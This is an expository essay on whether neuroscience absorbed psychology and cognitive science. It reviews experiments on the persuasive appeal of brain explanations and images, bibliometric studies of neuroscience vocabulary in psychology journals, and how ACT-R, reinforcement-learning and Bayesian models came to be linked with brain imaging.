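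Schwartz, Lilienfeld and colleagues replied to Tryon in *Psychology and Neuroscience* that reproducing a behaviour in a network proves that the brain could work that way, but that showing it does takes further evidence. They added that nobody had yet worked out the laws connecting brain activity to psychological processes well enough to merge the two fields. They thought it more useful, for now, to study experience and behaviour than brains when the question is how immigrants adjust to a new country or what family members read into one another's remarks. They therefore argued that hiring committees, funders and those who train students should support several approaches.

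A department that accepted Tryon's position might hire people who build computational models rather than people who scan brains, and Iowa's advertisement welcomes such modellers. The reply from Schwartz and colleagues does not count the posts lost to neuroscience. Its recommendation does not depend on that number, because departments could hire the right number of neuroscientists and still be wrong to assume that every question should be answered at the level of neuroscience.

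### Does a brain scan make a bad explanation look good?

Psychologists who resent the growth of neuroscience often suspect that brain data impress people too much. Experimenters have tested two versions of this suspicion, one about words and one about pictures.

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested how neuroscience language affects people's judgments of explanations. They briefly described 18 findings from psychology and gave each one a good or a bad explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which just repeats the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which didn't help explain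 the result.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the experiment, in which 81 novices, 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts rated explanations from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included it.

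The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, put the benefit of adding neuroscience at about one point on the seven-point scale and pointed out that it might not come from the neuroscience itself. The versions with brain scans were longer and seemed to give two explanations instead of one, so any scientific-sounding padding might have worked as well.

The evidence on pictures came from *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007). In the first experiment, 156 students read made-up news articles about brain research, one of which concluded that watching television improves arithmetic because both activities engage the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. They rated the reasoning highest in the article with the brain image. The second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain images with colourful maps of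 activity that looked less like a brain. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using scans to catch criminals, and those who saw a brain image agreed more that scans could serve as lie detectors.

The effects were small, at 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, and the second result (*t* = 1.85) would not have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. The first comparison was also slightly uneven, because the bar graph showed only the overall activity of the temporal lobe, while the brain picture showed activity in similar places during television and arithmetic. The article's argument depended on that similarity, so a reader could reasonably have found the argument stronger with the picture.

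Other researchers struggled to repeat the result. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, using the article about criminals, which had given the largest original effect. They pooled their data with the original data and estimated that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah also found that images had little effect, and Farah told Munoz (2013) that she was "reassured". However, results from Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues, reported by KNKX (2013), suggest that images can still influence people under some conditions, perhaps when the image stands out and readers have little other information.

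Written neuroscience had more effect than brain pictures. Michael and colleagues repeated Weisberg's experiment five times with bad explanations only. When they added her data, irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings by 0.40 points on the seven-point scale. That is less than half of Neuroskeptic's one point, but the confidence interval, from 0.23 to 0.57, is well above zero. They suggested, plausibly, that the pictures had failed because McCabe and Castel's articles already described brain research, so the text may have persuaded readers before they looked at the image.

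Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues tested that idea and the objection about padding in four experiments with 385 students, reported in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015). In the first, students rated explanations presented alone, with an irrelevant sentence about the brain, or with that sentence and a brain image. The sentence raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, and the image did not raise them further. Later experiments replaced the neuroscience with equally irrelevant material from social science or from prestigious natural sciences, and neither made the explanations as appealing. Students who did better on tests of analytical thinking were no more resistant to the effect of the neuroscience.

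Neither length nor the general prestige of hard science fully explains the appeal of neuroscience explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that longer explanations were more satisfying and that neuroscience separately increased satisfaction. When 255 people chose between a good and a bad explanation, they generally picked the good one, unless only the bad one included neuroscience. Any reference to the brain was enough, even without jargon.

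Two accounts of the appeal remain. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that people see the brain as the engine of the mind, so any mention of it seems to explain a thought or feeling. A later study by Weisberg's group found that people similarly prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes across several sciences. The two accounts are compatible if readers want an explanation from one level down, which for psychology is the brain. Such readers make the mistake Marr warned against when he compared studying neurons to studying feathers.

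The size of the effect depends on the reader and the example. Väth and colleagues had 430 people rate the explanations online, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. In their classroom experiment, 887 biology and biochemistry students saw only explanations of the curse of knowledge, and the neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to +2. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments and about 13,800 people still found a mild effect among lay readers, which was stronger on how satisfied they felt than on how they voted on a mock jury.

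### Editors, hiring committees and funders

No one in the experiments had to choose a colleague, accept a paper or award a grant. Participants briefly read made-up paragraphs, whereas members of a hiring committee read publications, hear a talk and argue with one another, and some of them know the candidate's field. Weisberg's experts resisted irrelevant neuroscience, and the experts in the study by Väth and colleagues rated bad explanations lower when they included it. But students already taking a course in cognitive neuroscience were swayed by it, and a social psychologist voting on a neuroscience appointment may know less about the brain than those students did.

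Evidence about working scientists comes mostly from what they publish and cite. *Method Matters* (Fellows, Heberlein and colleagues, 2005) compared the impact of brain-imaging papers with that of lesion papers, which infer what a brain area does from the abilities people lose when it is damaged. Both use brain data, so if scientists valued brain data of any kind, lesion papers should benefit as much as imaging papers do. Lesion studies also have an advantage in principle, because they can show that an area is necessary for a task, while a scan shows only that it is active.

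Citations are an awkward measure of prestige, however, because they also depend on how many later papers use the same method. Suppose researchers published 100 imaging papers and 100 lesion papers last year. This year they publish 300 imaging papers and 100 lesion papers, and each one cites two of last year's papers that used its own method. Last year's imaging papers will average six citations and the lesion papers two, even if imaging has no more prestige.

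*The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* describes how the number of researchers using a method can affect what scientists believe. Imaging researchers usually reach a new problem first and in greater numbers, so they tend to dominate the discussion, and a lesion study that confirms their result then seems to add little. Medina (2017) sees a clear decline in the use of cognitive neuropsychology, which tests theories of the mind on patients with brain damage, and cites Fellows and colleagues as part of the evidence. He attributes the decline to sociological factors and the practical difficulty of working with patients, and maintains that the method is as useful as ever. A psychologist can recruit thirty volunteers for a scanning study by advertising on campus, but may need years to find thirty people with damage in the same small area of the brain.

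There is more direct evidence that other academics look down on psychology. In a 1998 survey, staff at Old Dominion University ranked it last of seven fields for importance, behind economics and sociology. Perilou Goddard, a former chair of the psychology department at Northern Kentucky University, told APS Observer that a centre for science and mathematics there had left out everyone in the department except a neuroscientist, who was accepted because he worked with rats, neurons and chemicals. This is a single anecdote from someone with a grievance, but unlike the experiments, it concerns a real decision by other scientists.

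Funders, too, may have favoured neural projects without being swayed by the prestige of brain data. In 2004, NIMH openly gave priority to behavioural research with links to biology, and Insel defended the policy by appealing to the needs of patients. An official who believes that treatments will come from understanding the brain will choose neural projects whether or not the application includes a brain image. To show that brain data had an unfair advantage, researchers would have to compare reviewers' scores for the same proposal with and without an irrelevant scan.

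## How much psychology changed, by the counts

In *The Neuroscientification of Psychology*, Haslam, Vylomova and colleagues (2022) searched the abstracts of 798,402 psychology articles published between 1965 and 2016. They compiled a dictionary of 522 terms specific to neuroscience and calculated the percentage of each year's abstracts that used at least one. They repeated the calculation for the 199 terms with the prefix "neur-".

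| Abstracts containing | 1965 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 522 terms | 9.15% | 16.45% |
| Any "neur-" term | 2.30% | 10.06% |
| Other terms only (by subtraction) | 6.85% | 6.39% |

The share of abstracts that used only other terms hardly changed, so the whole net increase came from abstracts with a "neur-" word. Some of that may reflect a change in vocabulary, with psychologists writing "neural" where they had once used an older anatomical term. But swapping one dictionary term for another could not have raised the overall share, which grew by four-fifths. Even so, five out of six abstracts in 2016 contained none of the 522 terms.

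### A straight line from the 1970s

From the mid-1970s the overall share rose by about the same fraction of a percentage point each year, which is hard to explain with any account that starts in the 1990s. The growth began before the Sloan Foundation's programme in cognitive science, more than ten years before Petersen and Posner's study of single words, and about fifteen years before the McDonnell-Pew centres opened. If scanners or the Decade of the Brain had set off the movement, the share should have risen faster in the 1990s. Nor did its growth vary with NIMH's budget, which grew by between about 3 and 17 per cent a year from 1980 to 2005.

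Money and scanners may still have mattered. Growth might have levelled off without them, and growth can stay steady even when one cause replaces another. A single topic can also change abruptly while the field around it changes gradually, as Bruer's study of attention research suggests.

Zagaria and Lombardi (2024) found a more uneven rise in a later count, *A new perspective on trends in psychology*. They searched all the peer-reviewed journals in PsycINFO, the American Psychological Association's database, for every third year from 1979 to 2018 and for 2020. Neuroscience papers rose from about 10 per cent of the total in 1979 to 25 per cent between 2009 and 2015, then fell to 20 per cent. They put the fastest growth in the late 1990s and the early 2010s, although the second date is hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in 2009. The share changed much less among papers in languages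 other than English, from just under 10 per cent in 1979 to a peak of about 12 per cent, then about 10 per cent in 2020.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the search terms. Zagaria and Lombardi searched titles, keywords and subject headings as well as abstracts, and they used broad patterns such as "nerv\*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. That pattern matches papers on anorexia nervosa as well as the nervous system. To keep out papers on neurosis, they excluded "neurot\*", which also matches "neurotransmitter". Haslam and colleagues used a larger and more specific dictionary and covered every year, so their count is the better guide to timing. In both counts, though, about a tenth of psychology papers already used neuroscience vocabulary before 1980.

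### The fastest change was in social and clinical journals

Haslam and colleagues found neuroscience terms most often in journals of neuropsychology and physiological psychology, and least often in social, developmental and educational journals. Experimental, cognitive and clinical journals fell in between. But use of the terms rose most steeply in social and clinical journals.

Accounts of this change usually focus on cognitive psychologists such as Posner, who brought methods for separating mental operations to brain imaging. If they had led the change, we would expect cognitive journals to have changed fastest. Social psychologists may simply have had more room to change, since a field that goes from 1 to 4 per cent has quadrupled its share even though its researchers still rarely mention the brain. Clinical researchers also had a financial reason to change, at least after 2004, when NIMH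 gave priority to work that linked illness to biology.

The usual story could still be partly right if psychologists who took up brain scanning published that work in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* or *NeuroImage*. Their methods would have changed completely, but the cognitive journals where they used to publish would show no increase. The overlap between the two fields did grow. Zagaria and Lombardi found that papers using both cognitive and neuroscientific terms rose from almost none in 1979 to slightly more than 5 per cent of the total by 2020.

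### Why an earlier count found so little

In the late 1990s, the best available evidence suggested that psychologists had paid little attention to neuroscience. Robins, Gosling and Craik (1999), in *An empirical analysis of trends in psychology*, compared the prominence of psychoanalysis, behaviourism, cognitive psychology and neuroscience. They searched for each school's vocabulary in dissertations and in four journals written for the whole discipline: *American Psychologist*, *Annual Review of Psychology*, *Psychological Bulletin* and *Psychological Review*. They also counted how often articles in those four journals cited each school's leading journals. Cognitive psychology was the most prominent school by these measures, and neuroscience had made only a modest gain.

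This surprised the researchers. According to *Psychological Science at the Crossroads* (American Scientist, 1998), an earlier account of the same work, they tried again with words such as "brain", "MRI" and "PET", and counted citations to any journal with "neuro" or "brain" in its title. They still found at most a slight rise. They suggested that their measures might lag behind events, or that neuroscience was growing mainly outside psychology.

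Spear (2007), in *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties?*, blamed the method. The main search used the terms "neurosci\*" and "neuropsy\*", which miss words such as "neuroimaging" and "neurobiology". Robins and colleagues chose their neuroscience journals by asking neuroscientists in psychology departments, who picked journals that published little on the human brain. Spear also doubted that four general journals could represent psychology. He thought a profession uses such journals to present itself to the world, while specialists mostly read and publish elsewhere.

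Spear repeated the original search and got nearly the same result. He then searched every peer-reviewed journal in PsycINFO for "neuro\*", leaving out neurosis and related words. This search showed steady growth in neuroscience since 1965. By 2005, neuroscience terms appeared in 11.9 per cent of articles, close to the 13.2 per cent for "cognit\*". Articles with both kinds of term were rare until about 1980 and then became steadily more common.

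Spear changed the search words and the journals at the same time, so his result cannot show which mattered more. The choice of journals probably did more to hide the change, because the extra searches from 1998 used broader words in the same four journals and still found little. Spear's result did not come from obscure journals at the edge of psychology either, since neuroscience words appeared in 11.3 per cent of articles when he searched a set of 58 core journals.

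The choice of journals still affects the answer. In *Diversity in Psychological Research Activities*, Otsuka, Ueda and Saiki (2021) used topic modelling, in which a computer finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They applied it to abstracts about visual search and the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Brain-related topics became more common over the years, though one was about eye movements, which psychologists can track without measuring the brain. The general journal *Psychological Science* had no such trend.

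Not every prestigious journal lagged. Wieczorek, Unger and Riebling (2021), in *Mapping the field of psychology*, sorted 528,488 abstracts into 100 topics and found that brain imaging grew faster than any other between 1995 and 2015, from about 0.5 to 1.6 per cent of the total. The growth came mainly from the ten journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of citations per article. This is less surprising because three of the top ten psychology journals in Spear's 2004 ranking by impact factor specialised in cognition and the brain.

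### What the leading departments were doing

Spear also looked up where members of five leading psychology departments (Stanford, Michigan, Yale, UCLA, and Illinois) had published between 1996 and 2005.

| Journal | Papers |
|---|---|
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 194 |
| *Journal of Neuroscience* | 125 |
| *Psychological Science* | 96 |
| *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* | 75 |
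| *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* / *American Psychologist* | 70 |
| *NeuroImage* | 66 |
| *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* | 65 |
| *Contemporary Psychology* | 64 |
| *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* | 61 |
| *Behavioral Neuroscience* | 60 |

Four of these are neuroscience journals, which together published 326 of the papers, and none of the journals listed is purely cognitive. This fits the idea that cognitive psychologists were publishing their brain research outside the cognitive journals. But some of the papers must have come from colleagues who had always studied animals or physiology, and without a similar list for the 1970s nobody can tell how much had changed. The figure for the *Journal of Neuroscience* may also be too low. Spear took it from a citation index that he said did not cover that journal, so the index may have included only some of its papers.

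In April 2006 Spear checked which of the five departments' 321 core staff also belonged to programmes in neuroscience or cognitive science. His departmental figures add up to 62 people, or 19 per cent, for each field (the totals he printed, 55 and 64, differ slightly). He counted 31 people in a separate category, joint programmes in cognitive neuroscience. The cognitive science figure is generous, because a third of those people were in a Michigan programme on culture and cognition. By this measure neuroscience was at least as well established as cognitive science in the best departments, but most psychologists there belonged to neither kind of programme.

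Spear concluded that psychology had no dominant school. Clinical and counselling psychologists earned about half of American psychology doctorates, while cognitive psychologists earned only 3 to 4 per cent each year between 1983 and 2004. He saw cognitive psychology and neuroscience as new specialties that had joined the older ones. The evidence supports him for psychology as a whole, but it does not settle what happened to cognitive psychology, because a specialty that small could change completely without much effect on the totals.

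A more recent count, *A comprehensive scan of psychological disciplines through self-identification on Google Scholar* (Denissen and Rauthmann, 2024), covered 6,532 profiles of researchers who had described themselves with at least one of ten labels and had more than 100 citations. The most common label was "cognitive neuroscience", used by 29 per cent, followed by "social psychology", used by 23 per cent. The share for cognitive neuroscience had risen strongly since 1980 before levelling off. The study did not search for "cognitive psychology", so its total leaves out everyone who used only that label. Cognitive neuroscience has become a common professional identity, but this count cannot show whether it has overtaken cognitive psychology.

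### A discipline outside psychology

Robins and colleagues underestimated neuroscience within psychology, but they had good reason to suspect that much of its growth was happening outside psychology. *Mapping change in large networks* (Rosvall and Bergstrom, 2008) used about 35 million citations among more than 7,000 journals, from 1997 to 2007, to map the boundaries between scientific fields.

Rosvall and Bergstrom grouped journals into fields by modelling a reader who follows citations at random from one journal to another. A group of journals counts as a field if the reader tends to stay within it for a long time. To avoid mistaking chance variation for real change, they made about 1,000 copies of each year's network, randomly raising or lowering the number of citations between journals. They treated a journal as a firm member of a field only if it stayed with the same group in at least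 95 per cent of the copies.

In 2001 neuroscience did not yet exist as a field on this map. Its future journals belonged to three others:

| Field in 2001 | Journals that later joined neuroscience | Firm members of the old field |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular and cell biology | 102 | 84 |
| Neurology | 80 | 75 |
| Psychology | 36 | 6 |

Two years later, only 5 of the 102 biology journals still belonged firmly to their old field. In 2005 neuroscience appeared as a separate field and became the fifth largest in science, after molecular and cell biology, physics, chemistry and medicine.

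Only about one in six of these 218 journals came from psychology, and most of those had been loosely attached to it. If authors moved in the same proportions as the journals, those who joined neuroscience came mainly from biology and medicine, which would count against absorption on the test of people. But journals are a rough guide to authors, and neuroscience as a whole is much broader than cognitive neuroscience. *The Changing Landscape of Neuroscience Research, 2006–2015* counts 340,210 papers for that decade, many of them about cells, proteins and genes. A few thousand cognitive psychologists could have moved into a field that size without changing it much, even if their departure had been a serious loss to cognitive psychology.

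### How psychology took over cognitive science

*What happened to cognitive science?* concludes that, judging by publications, psychology, and cognitive psychology in particular, has largely "subsumed" cognitive science. Universities also disagreed widely about what a cognitive science degree should include.

Gentner accepted that psychology had become too dominant, but did not regard the lack of a unified theory as a failure. She cited Cooper's figures on submissions to the journal *Cognitive Science*, for which authors could name more than one field. Psychology's share fell from 78.0 per cent in 2002–2006 to 70.7 per cent in 2015–2019, so it may have stopped growing. The share for AI and computer science also fell, from 25.3 to 11.6 per cent. In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) went further than Gentner,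 arguing that the field was thriving and that the critics had judged it by the wrong criteria.

Psychologists could come to dominate cognitive science while adopting neural methods themselves, because a count of authors' disciplines doesn't measure their methods. A psychologist who switches from reaction times to fMRI still adds to psychology's share of the journal.

Psychology's share of a journal's papers can rise even while psychologists are leaving. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers a year, of which 40 are by psychologists, 30 by AI researchers and 30 by others. Then 20 of the AI papers disappear because their authors have gone into industry, and 10 of the psychologists' papers go to *NeuroImage* instead. That leaves 70 papers, 30 of them by psychologists. Psychology's share has risen from 40 to 43 per cent, although the number of papers by psychologists has fallen by a quarter.

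Reviewers for *Cognitive Science* seem to have favoured behavioural experiments. Gentner asked reviewers for the journal and its associated conference to stop insisting that every paper include an experiment on human subjects, so brain scans had probably not pushed such experiments aside. Cognitive science seems to have lost its mix of disciplines mostly because psychologists stayed or arrived while AI researchers left, which could have happened without any growth in neuroscience.

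### What a matching word proves

Studies that used only behaviour or computational models remained common across psychology journals as a whole, which suggests that neuroscience did not absorb psychology's methods. In 2016, Haslam and colleagues found neuroscience terms in 16.45 per cent of abstracts. That figure is roughly an upper limit on the share of neural studies, because a researcher who scans brains can hardly write an abstract without using such a term. In Zagaria and Lombardi's broader search, the share never rose above about 25 per cent. PsycINFO added an average of about 159,000 papers a year between 2015 and 2020, so even at that peak rate, nearly 120,000 a year had no connection with neuroscience that the search could detect.

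The methods used in some journals did change. Researchers publishing in *Psychophysiology*, which already specialised in bodily measurements, used to study mostly heart rate and the electrical conductance of the skin. According to *Mapping 60 Years of Psychophysiology*, "ERP", the brain's electrical response to an event, became the most common term in titles in the decade from 1984 and remained so until 2023. In the last of those decades, none of the ten most common terms was a measure of the body outside the brain. One kind of physiological measurement seems to have displaced another. To test whether purely behavioural work also declined, someone would have to go through the main cognitive journals and record what each study measured.

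Word counts cannot do this because they count a passing mention of neuroscience the same as a brain scan. Imagine three abstracts about memory. The first reports scans of thirty people, the second reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus recalled fewer words, and the third reports a list-learning experiment and ends by suggesting that its results "may inform neural theories". All three would count as neuroscience, although the third study could be entirely behavioural. Word counts also cannot help with the test of questions, which requires reading the studies.

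Old work can also get a new name. Spear noted that one could see "neuroscience" as a new label for physiological psychology, which psychologists had practised for generations. Zagaria and Lombardi acknowledged that a critic might say they had measured the rise and fall of each school's language, not of the school itself. They replied that their results agreed with earlier studies, but several of those studies also searched for words and could have the same fault.

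Computational models are especially easy to misclassify. Zagaria and Lombardi used the pattern "neur\*", which matches "neural network", so a computer model of learning built without any brain data would count as neuroscience. Spear's pattern, "neuro\*", would not match the same phrase, because "neural" has no "o".

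## What became of computational models of the mind

To find out whether psychologists gave up modelling, someone has to read their papers, not just search them for words. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice did this on a small scale in *The Declining Influence of Cognitive Theorising* (2009), looking for information-processing models in two journals. He found 28 models in the 41 papers that *Cognitive Neuropsychology* published in 1989 and 1990, when the journal was at its most influential. In the August and September 2008 issues of the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, which he considered roughly its modern equivalent, only three of the 27 papers had a model that he could class as cognitive. One used a general theory of the mind called ACT-R, another had a very simple model of naming, and the third had models of how people start and suppress speech, laid out partly according to brain anatomy.

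If each of the 28 models came from a different paper, the share fell from 68 to 11 per cent. With only 27 papers, the true figure for 2008 could plausibly be from 2 to 29 per cent, but even 29 is far below 68. The bigger problem is that Shallice compared different journals as well as different years. Contributors to *Cognitive Neuropsychology* were testing theories of the mind, so the journal was bound to contain many models. If the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* had printed just as few in its first issues in 1989, the comparison would show only that the two journals published different kinds of work, not that modelling had declined. Shallice called his evidence "very flimsy" but still assumed the decline, which he blamed mainly on how science is organised.

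He also counted only box-and-arrow models, but a psychologist who replaces such a diagram with a working simulation is still modelling. Shallice noted that connectionist models, which are networks of simple connected units, had spread through the subjects that psychologists once described with these diagrams. Many of the networks kept the diagrams' structure. A 1996 network that simulates reading aloud has the same layout as a diagram from 1973, and a 2005 model by Neil Burgess and Graham Hitch corresponds roughly to the phonological loop that Hitch and Baddeley had proposed three decades earlier.

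In 2009, though, Shallice saw almost no links between these networks and brain imaging. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, attribute the gap to the lack of a method for testing a running model against brain activity. Early imaging researchers looked in the brain for the boxes in cognitive psychologists' diagrams, but they had no way to test the computational models, so cognitive science and cognitive neuroscience "parted ways in the 1990s".

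### ACT-R in the scanner

Researchers using ACT-R were among those who found a way. ACT-R (short for "adaptive control of thought – rational") is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mental components from which researchers build models of particular tasks. Its central component is a list of if–then rules. For example, a rule for subtraction might be "if the upper digit is smaller than the lower one, add ten and remember that a borrowing is in progress". ACT-R also has modules for vision, hearing, hand movements, memory and other functions. The modules work in parallel, but each can do only one thing at a time.

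Psychologists first developed ACT-R from behaviour alone. In *A central circuit of the mind*, Anderson, Fincham and colleagues (2008) then matched four of ACT-R's modules to four brain regions. For example, they linked the retrieval of facts to a region in the prefrontal cortex, and changes in how a person represents a problem to a region in the parietal cortex.

Matching modules to regions allows a model to predict a brain signal before anyone enters a scanner. As the model works through a task, it produces a record of when each module is busy. Call this *D*(*u*), which is 1 when the module is busy and 0 when it is idle. If *H* is the slow blood response to a brief burst of activity, the predicted signal at time *t* is

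*B*(*t*) = sum over all earlier times *u* of *D*(*u*) × *H*(*t* − *u*)

In other words, the signal adds up the delayed responses from every earlier moment when the module was busy.

Borst, Taatgen and colleagues (2010), in *The Neural Correlates of Problem States*, used this method to test a theory of multitasking. A problem state is an intermediate result a person must keep in mind, such as 3*x* = 12 when solving 3*x* − 10 = 2. According to their model, people can hold only one at a time. Participants alternated between entering one digit of a ten-column subtraction and typing one letter of a ten-letter string. In the hard subtraction, they had to remember whether they had borrowed. In the hard typing task, the word disappeared after the first letter, so they had to remember the word and their place in it. In half the trials, they also listened to a story.

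When both tasks were hard, the model had to swap one problem state for the other at every step. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus, the region matched to problem states, should therefore increase by more than the separate effects of the two hard tasks combined. For the region that controls the hand, the model predicted the same total activity in every condition, whereas someone who expected harder tasks to increase activity everywhere would have wrongly predicted more in the hard ones. People click the mouse equally often in every condition but more slowly in the hard ones, so the signal should be lower and last longer.

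Ten students provided complete data. The intraparietal sulcus was more active when either task was hard. The extra activity when both were hard only just reached statistical significance in trials with the story (*p* = 0.049) and did not appear in trials without it. Some of the other predictions also failed. Borst and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was plausible and could be in that region, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

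When such a prediction fails, it is hard to tell whether the model or the choice of brain region is wrong. Borst and colleagues did not assume that each region serves only one module. *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition* describes a later attempt to derive the matches between modules and regions from a meta-analysis of imaging data, and *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* links parts of ACT-R's memory system to specific brain circuits. These researchers were still asking what steps people go through, and they used brain imaging because behaviour alone could not rule out enough of the possible models.

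### From a prediction error to a brain signal

In model-based imaging, researchers take a quantity that exists only inside a model and look for brain activity that rises and falls with it. The best-known example is the prediction error, the difference between the reward a person expected and the reward that arrived. It comes from models of reinforcement learning, in which a person or machine learns from rewards which actions are worth choosing. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, set out a common version, the Rescorla–Wagner model:

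prediction error = reward − expected value

new value = expected value + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose someone expects a slot machine to be worth 0.5 and wins 1. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new value is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the person plays the same machine twice more, wins once and then gets nothing, the model gives:

| Play | Expected value | Reward | Prediction error | New value |
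|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0 | −0.68 | 0.544 |

The first two rewards are the same size, so a brain area that responds only to reward should respond equally to both. An area that tracks the prediction error should respond less to the second, and its activity should fall below its usual level after the third play.

To test this, the analyst makes a timeline with a spike of 0.5 when the first result appears, 0.4 at the second, −0.68 at the third and zero everywhere else. The analyst then blurs the spikes with the slow blood response and uses the resulting smooth curve as one of the *x* terms in the equation fitted to every voxel. If the *b* for that term is reliably above zero, the voxel's signal follows the prediction error.

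Nobody can observe the learning rate, so the analyst has to estimate it from the person's choices. That requires a second rule to turn values into choices. For two machines worth *V*₁ and *V*₂, the usual one is

chance of choosing machine 1 = e^(*βV*₁) ÷ (e^(*βV*₁) + e^(*βV*₂))

where *β* sets how consistently the person picks the better machine. If the machines are worth 0.6 and 0.5 and *β* is 2.5, the chance is 56 per cent. A computer searches for the learning rate and *β* that make the person's actual choices most probable. The behavioural model has to come first, because without it the analyst has no prediction errors to look for.

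The results have been among the more consistent in the field. Dopamine neurons fire in patterns that closely resemble prediction errors, and Loosen and colleagues report that imaging studies built on these models suggest the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the frontal cortex are important for anticipating and processing reward. Several studies have found weaker prediction errors in people with depression, but others have not.

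A good match does not prove that the brain uses this rule. With a learning rate of 0.3, the three errors in the example would be 0.5, 0.35 and −0.755, which form almost the same curve as before. It would be hard to distinguish the two rates using the scan, and rival learning rules can make predictions that are just as similar. Researchers often still need behavioural data to choose between them.

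Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Computational neuroscience*, describe reinforcement learning as a theory from computer science that is now central to understanding how the brain makes decisions based on reward. An older part of the theory comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published their model in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals. Their model came out of basic behavioural research, and neuroscientists later adopted it.

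### Bayesian models grew up with statistics and AI

Bayesian models of cognition, by contrast, start by working out from the rules of probability what a person ought to conclude from uncertain evidence, given what the person already believes.

Suppose someone glimpses a bushy tail in a dark garden where nine out of ten visiting animals are cats and the rest are foxes. A fox would give that impression 80 per cent of the time and a cat 20 per cent. The probability of a fox is

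(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.31

so "cat" is the better guess. In a laboratory where half the pictures show foxes, the same glimpse would make a fox 80 per cent likely. Participants who bring their expectations from the garden will say "cat" too often, and a psychologist may record this as a bias. Kriegeskorte and Douglas report that Bayesian models have explained several classic biases in this way, as the result of assumptions that are wrong in the experiment but useful in ordinary life.

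The calculation doesn't involve neurons. It belongs to Marr's top level, and researchers can test it by asking people what they saw. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe this branch of cognitive science as "unencumbered by the need to make sense of brain data", which they regard as both a strength and a weakness. Modellers could take on problems that were out of reach for anyone who insisted on realistic neurons. One of their examples is a child who sees an escalator for the first time and immediately forms a concept of it, including what it is for. A Bayesian model can explain how the child could learn so much from one example by drawing on extensive prior knowledge of objects, people and their goals. But the calculations quickly become enormous, and such models don't explain how a brain could perform them on about 20 watts.

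Bayesian modellers have paid some attention to the brain. Loosen and colleagues list imaging studies of how people combine information from different senses and how they revise beliefs about a changing world, but say researchers use the models most often to describe behaviour. The modellers' closest partners were in statistics and machine learning. Their partnership was much the same alliance of cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence that Piccinini said cognitive neuroscience was replacing, and it produced new theories throughout the years when brain imaging grew fastest.

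### Cognitive computational neuroscience

By the 2010s some researchers wanted to bring these separate lines of work together. In September 2017 more than 600 people attended the first conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, or CCN. Naselaris, Bassett and colleagues wrote in *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience* that cognitive science, artificial intelligence and neuroscience shared a goal but worked largely independently. The new conference left out linguistics, philosophy and anthropology, three of the six disciplines in Sloan's hexagon. Its sponsors included NSF and the US Office of Naval Research, as well as Google, DeepMind and Microsoft.

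The organisers had counted papers in Google Scholar to see how much the three fields overlapped, using "machine learning" as the search term for AI. They divided the number of papers that mentioned both of two fields by the average number for each field. If one field had 1,000 papers, another had 3,000, and 100 papers mentioned both, the overlap would be 100 ÷ 2,000, or 0.05. The overlaps stayed below 0.1 from 1986 onwards, though they had grown over the previous 10 to 15 years. The fields had not merged, and the count provides no evidence that neuroscience had absorbed cognitive science by then.

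Kriegeskorte and Douglas set out a programme for the new field the following year. They began with Allen Newell's 1973 complaint that psychologists were playing twenty questions with nature. Psychologists tested one yes-or-no hypothesis after another, and Newell doubted that the answers would ever add up to an account of how the mind works. Kriegeskorte and Douglas thought brain-imaging researchers were doing the same by asking, study after study, whether a particular mental module could be found in the brain. They wanted models that could do the whole task, starting from the same images or sounds that people receive. The models also had to explain people's behaviour and brain activity, using components that real neurons could implement.

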